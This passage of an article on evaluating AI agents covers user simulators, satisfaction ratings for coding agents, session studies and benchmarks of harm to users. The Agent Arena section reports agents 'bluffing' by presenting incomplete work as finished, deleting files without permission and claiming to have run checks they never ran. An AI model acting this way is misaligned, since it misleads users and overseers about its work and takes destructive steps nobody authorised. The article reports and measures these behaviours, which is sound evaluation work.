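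Kantharuban and Mueller's method, CUE, can either imitate the person in a particular recording or invent a new user by generating a new embedding. They tested it on 483 of the human conversations from the larger τ-bench study, again with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They compared it with the standard simulator, which has no persona, and with several other methods. One, from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), generates personas that make the simulator behave more realistically. Another, RealUserSim, extracts a written persona from a real conversation.

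The agent succeeded 61% of the time with people in this set. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between that rate and its success rate with each simulator. CUE and RealUserSim imitated the people in the recordings.

| Model playing the user | No persona | *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* | RealUserSim | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 45 | 43 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 22 | 11 | 9 |
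| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 34 | 32 | 12 |

CUE was more accurate than the other persona methods, but it clearly beat the standard simulator only with Gemini. With Llama it was much worse. CUE had read the recording it was imitating, which could have revealed how the conversation ended. But its errors were almost the same with newly invented users (32, 10 and 12 points), so such leaks can't explain much of these results. In that version of the test, RealUserSim had a lower error than CUE with GPT-5.4 Mini, at 5 points.

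A simulated user can sound more human without producing a more accurate success rate. With GPT-5.4 Mini, a language-model judge nearly always recognised the simulator without a persona, which scored 0.44 on a test where lower is better. The personas from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reduced this to 0.09, the best result for that model, but raised the error in the success rate from 9 points to 22. A persona can make the task harder by making the customer vaguer or more stubborn than the real participants were.

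CUE was also better than most of the other methods at reproducing the kinds of mistakes that agents made with people. In a test on the documents from SimulatorArena, the quality of the result differed from the human version by 2.2 points out of 10 for CUE with GPT-5.4 Mini, compared with 5.8 for RealUserSim. Two people working on the same document differed by about 0.9 to 1.5 points. Kantharuban and Mueller haven't tested whether CUE ranks several agents in the same order as people would.

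### Checking a subset with people

Zhou and colleagues suggest that benchmark developers keep using simulators to compare agents broadly, then have people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. Developers should report whether the ranking of the agents and the main conclusions stay the same with people. If they use human conversations to improve the simulator, they should evaluate it on different ones.

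They also advise reporting behaviour, success rates and user ratings separately, since a simulator can match people on one but not another. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) similarly recommends reporting a simulator's fidelity together with its effect on each agent and its agreement with the ranking of the agents.

A small test with people can reveal a large error but can't reliably rank agents with similar success rates. If two agents each succeed about 60% of the time and each talks to 50 people, their success rates have to differ by almost 20 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 500 conversations per agent, about as many as the larger τ-bench study collected for one agent, a difference of six points would be enough.

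## Studies with real users

Paying people to hold hundreds of conversations with each agent is expensive, but a company with a deployed agent already has thousands of users. They bring their own tasks and react in ways that a simulator can only imitate. A language model can fill in a satisfaction survey, but it has no deadline and won't have to maintain the code the agent writes. Only people can show whether users are satisfied, how much effort they spend, whether they trust the agent too much, and how using it changes them.

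### Star ratings from users of a coding agent

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from people who used the open-source coding agent OpenHands for their everyday work. Whenever the agent finished a piece of work and stopped, the chat window prompted the user to rate it from one to five stars. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users. Each new conversation used one of two versions of the agent, chosen at random, as in an A/B test.

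Users rated only about 5% of the sessions, 1,747 in all, with an average of 4.07 stars. A plain A/B test would ignore the rest. Chen and colleagues' method, PULSE, has a model predict the missing ratings from 15 features of each session. Some features describe the user, such as the number and tone of their messages. Others describe the agent's failures, such as insufficient testing, or signs of progress, such as pushing code to the project's repository. The method then combines ratings and predictions for each version of the agent:

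estimated satisfaction = average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

λ sets how much the predictions count, and the method picks the value that makes the estimate most precise. Suppose an agent's rated sessions average 4.1 stars, and the model predicts 4.0 for those sessions and 3.8 for the unrated ones. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 4.1 + 0.5 × (3.8 − 4.0), or 4.0. If the model is half a star too generous everywhere, both predictions rise by the same amount and the error cancels out.

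On average, the 95% confidence intervals were 39.5% narrower than those of a plain A/B test. When Chen and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the plain test's interval for the difference ran from −3.95% to 11.78%, so the newer model might have been worse. Using the predictions narrowed the interval to between 1.99% and 8.06%.

The predictions correlated with real ratings at only 0.29, which is too weak to narrow the intervals this much. Language models that judged the whole session did even worse (0.14 to 0.23). With unlimited unrated sessions, predictions that correlate with the ratings at r reduce an interval to √(1 − r²) of its width. At 0.29 the reduction is about 4%, and a 40% reduction requires a correlation of about 0.8. The model may have been trained on some of the same ratings its predictions were later combined with, which would make it look too accurate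 and the intervals too narrow. The plain intervals are therefore safer to rely on.

### What users preferred

The study tested four changes to the agent:

| Change | Effect on satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +5.9% |
| GPT-5 instead of Claude Sonnet 4 | −7.8% |
| Showing the user a task list that the agent keeps up to date | +3.1% |
| Summarising the history after 80 steps instead of 120, to save money | No measurable loss |

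The gains from Claude Sonnet 4 and the task list were statistically significant only with the predictions included.

Rated sessions with GPT-5 had 32% fewer user messages and 16% fewer code pushes than those with Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues suggest that users gave up sooner. Fewer messages could also mean that GPT-5 needed less help, but its lower ratings make that less likely. GPT-5 also ran with high reasoning effort, so long waits, which most benchmarks don't penalise, may have annoyed people.

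Chen and colleagues then compared the ratings with seven benchmarks for similar kinds of work. In this table, positive numbers favour GPT-5 and negative ones favour Claude Sonnet 4:

| Kind of task | Difference in user ratings (%) | Difference on the benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing failed automated checks | 24.1 | 28.9 |
| Fixing issues in a codebase | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Writing tests | 4.0 | 21.8 |
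| Administrative tasks | −4.6 | −0.8 |
| Fixing underspecified issues | −6.1 | 15.8 |
| Research | −7.8 | 14.6 |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9 | 19.0 |

GPT-5 did better on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven kinds of task. Chen and colleagues report a weak negative correlation between ratings and benchmarks, given as −0.18 in one part of the paper and −0.11 in another. The correlation calculated from their published numbers is about +0.3. With only seven pairs, none of these values is clearly different from zero.

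Most of the rating differences are also uncertain. With 150 ratings per model, the plain test of the two Claude models had a margin of error of about 8 points. Some kinds of task may have had as few as 35 ratings, which would double the margin to about 16 points. Only the differences in the first and last rows are larger than that. The strongest evidence that a benchmark ranked the wrong model higher therefore comes from writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 led by 19 points on the benchmark but users rated it 17.9% lower.

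### Users who don't leave a rating

People who rated a session had usually sent more messages than people who didn't. The other 14 features differed little between rated and unrated sessions, so Chen and colleagues think people who left no rating probably ran into similar problems.

Users who leave no rating could still be less satisfied in ways that the features don't capture. Suppose users would give half of all sessions five stars and the other half two, for a true average of 3.5. If 8% of the satisfied users leave a rating but only 2% of the dissatisfied ones do, then 5% of sessions get a rating, as in this study, and the average rating is 4.4. PULSE assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population, so it can't reliably remove this bias. A comparison between two agents is still fair if the bias is the same for both, but an agent that drives unhappy users away before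 they rate it will look better than it is.

A high rating also doesn't mean the work is correct. In the OpenHands sessions, the correlation between ratings and pushing code was only 0.12. The people who played customers on τ-bench approved of many conversations that left the database in the wrong state.

### How people correct coding agents

Recorded sessions show how people behave even when they don't leave a rating. The September 2026 release of SWE-chat contains almost 18,000 coding sessions and 229,000 user messages from more than 700 projects. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the user committed, a pattern Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months.

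A language model sorted the sessions by how the user behaved. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects the agent's work in detail. "Vague requesters" leave decisions to the agent, and "mind changers" redirect the work partway through. Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of vibe-coding sessions and 8.0% of the others, so benchmarks in which the user reverses a goal reflect only a small share of these sessions.

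Users of Claude Code, the most common agent in the collection, corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their messages. Including interruptions, the figure was 50.2%. The rate was similar in vibe-coding sessions, so people still steer the agent when they let it write all the code. Yet a language-model judge gave sessions an average success score of 73 out of 100. Many sessions evidently succeeded only after the user stepped in, and a success rate alone would not reflect that work.

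The collection contains few abandoned sessions, and including more would lower this average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 58.6 if abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and counted as zero.

About 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit, and users deleted most of the rest. In vibe-coding sessions the share was 65%, either because the code was better or because users checked it less. A security scan gives some support to the second explanation. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 when the user and the agent shared the writing and 0.12 when the user wrote everything. Some users may therefore trust the agent too much, although vibe coding may also be more common in projects that are prone to such flaws.

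### Ranking agents from real sessions

OpenHands compared two versions of an agent at a time. Agent Arena, a leaderboard that the company Arena launched in June 2026, uses a similar approach to compare dozens of models. Arena's website assigns a model at random to each session and doesn't tell the user which one. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead makes head-to-head comparisons of agents that operate a computer.

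As of November 2026, Arena gives equal weight to four signals:

- Task completion: whether the user's last click on a task was to approve or disapprove of the result.
- Praise versus complaint: whether the user's messages about a task contain more explicit praise than complaint.
- Steerability: how well the agent avoids corrections and responds to them.
- Bash reliability: how rarely a command fails because of the agent's own mistake.

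For each signal, the leaderboard reports

effect of a model = average result with that model − average result across all models

Because assignment is random, no model gets easier tasks or more patient users on average, so the difference estimates the effect of the model. But the score is relative to the other models, so adding a strong one lowers it even if the model's own results stay the same.

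Two of the signals originally gave no credit for avoiding mistakes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, steerability used to measure only whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user's correction. An agent that fixed nine of its ten mistakes would have scored higher than one that made a single mistake and didn't fix it. Since 30 September the signal has covered every turn that a judge can assess. Arena made a similar change to the command-line signal in October, because the old version measured only how quickly agents recovered from errors. Many models' scores shifted as a result.

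Agent Arena covers a wider range of work than SWE-chat. In one week around its launch, the site recorded 128,244 sessions. Writing code made up only 17.5% of the tasks, and others included research, planning and creating documents. Arena found that most people begin by handing over a whole job, but after the first response they take back control far more often than they give up more of it.

The task-completion signal has the same weakness as star ratings, because people choose whether to click and may approve work that is wrong. Agents sometimes encourage this by presenting incomplete work as finished, which Arena calls "bluffing". In October, Arena released a separate Alignment Index that measures bluffing, actions the user didn't authorise and false claims about what the user said, across 27 models and 90,000 sessions. Arena reports that even the leading models sometimes deleted files without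 permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

### When the user's effort adds value

Measures such as User Correction and burden-adjusted success treat the user's work as something to minimize. *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025; not the EvoCode-Bench team) argues that this work can also improve the result. Its framework, collaborative effort scaling, plots the value of the joint result against the user's effort. A good agent makes further effort worthwhile and doesn't frustrate users into leaving early.

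Five case studies illustrate the problem, most of them as short scenarios:

- Data analysis: an agent delivers a full report with hundreds of lines of code. The data scientist can't digest it and misses its wrong assumptions.
- Travel: an agent plans a week in Rome without explaining its choices. The tourist asks more and more questions, gets poor answers and gives up.
- Finance: a new parent realises that they want less risk than they first said. The agent can't reconcile the two and gives contradictory advice.
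- Education: a student gets step-by-step answers to their maths homework but doesn't learn how to solve the problems.
- Mathematics: a professor gets one useful idea from an agent but spends so long checking flawed proofs that working alone would have been faster.

Shen and colleagues propose three measures, each averaged over many tasks:

- Overall utility: the best score that the joint work reaches at any point.
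- Refinement gain: the best score minus the score of the first draft.
- Usability drop: the score at the point where an impatient user would quit, minus the score at the end. The tester sets how many rounds without progress this user tolerates.

Suppose a travel plan scores 0.5 in the first draft, stays there for two more rounds and then reaches 0.8. The overall utility is 0.8 and the refinement gain is 0.3. A user who quits after two rounds without progress leaves with a plan that scores 0.5, so the usability drop is −0.3.

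The framework has so far been tested only in simulation. GPT-4o played a traveller with hidden preferences, and each conversation could last up to 30 rounds. The score combined common-sense checks with the traveller's requirements. One version of the agent had an extra planning step to decide whether to involve the user. The table compares the overall utility of both versions with the score of an agent working alone.

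| Model | Alone | With the user | With the user and the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.617 | 0.680 | 0.681 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.572 | 0.450 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4o | 0.518 | 0.507 | 0.544 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.482 | 0.534 | 0.539 |

The comparison favours the conversations, because overall utility counts the best plan from any round, while the agent working alone submits only one plan. When GPT-4o worked with the user, its final plans scored 0.479 and 0.492, both below the 0.518 it scored alone.

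Claude Sonnet 4 reached almost the same overall utility with and without the extra step, but its usability drop was larger with the step. An impatient user would have lost 35% of the final score with the step and 21% without it, because the extra step made the agent take longer to make progress.

Shen and colleagues measured effort by the number of rounds, which they acknowledge is crude. Confirming a hotel and checking a seven-day itinerary each count as one round. Measuring the difference in effort would require studying real users, for example by recording how long they spend reading and how much they edit.

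### Effects on the user

The student in the education example got the answers they wanted and might well have given the agent a top rating, but the harm would appear only in the next exam. Other harms develop over many conversations. Someone who talks to an AI companion every day for months may come to depend on it, even though each reply would pass a safety test.

Most safety tests score individual replies, so they can't detect effects that accumulate. They also tend to be designed for one kind of user, although a model may respond differently to a teenager or to someone writing in a different dialect. A test that classifies text can identify a manipulative reply but can't show whether it changed anyone's decision.

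To measure such harms, researchers have to link the model's behaviour to a change in the person, for example in what they believe, how they make decisions or how well they work without the AI. Controlled experiments can test this link, and user surveys combined with chat logs can suggest how common the effect is outside the laboratory. Once an experiment has shown that a behaviour causes harm, a cheaper automated test can check new models for that behaviour. Simulated users are useful here because researchers can't ethically encourage a child to become attached to a chatbot to measure the harm.

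*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) presents a large automated test of this kind, with only simulated users. It collects 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, covering psychological, physical and social effects. Each metric describes a behaviour that the model should either show or avoid. In learning, for example, guiding a student towards their own solution is desirable, while doing the work for them without instruction is harmful.

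For each metric, a language model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the tested model, and a judge model decides whether the behaviour being measured occurred. Ten models took part in 48,540 conversations, with six conversations for each metric and model. They showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the evaluations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. In a sample of cases, the judge agreed with the majority of human experts 83.3% of the time (Cohen's kappa of 0.667).

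ImpactBench's scenarios deliberately put pressure on the models, so they probably fail more often than in ordinary use. The benchmark also measures behaviour that experts or earlier research associate with harm, not harm itself, so the 53.1% doesn't mean that nearly half of all conversations with these models harm someone. Six turns are too few to reproduce months of growing dependence, and a simulated teenager has no wellbeing to measure before and after the conversation.

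On the project's website, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that learning and skill development was the weakest area. Models showed the desirable behaviour in 45.9% of evaluations in this area and avoided the harmful one in only 16.3%. Researchers could find out how much this matters by randomly assigning students to different models and later testing what they can do without a model.
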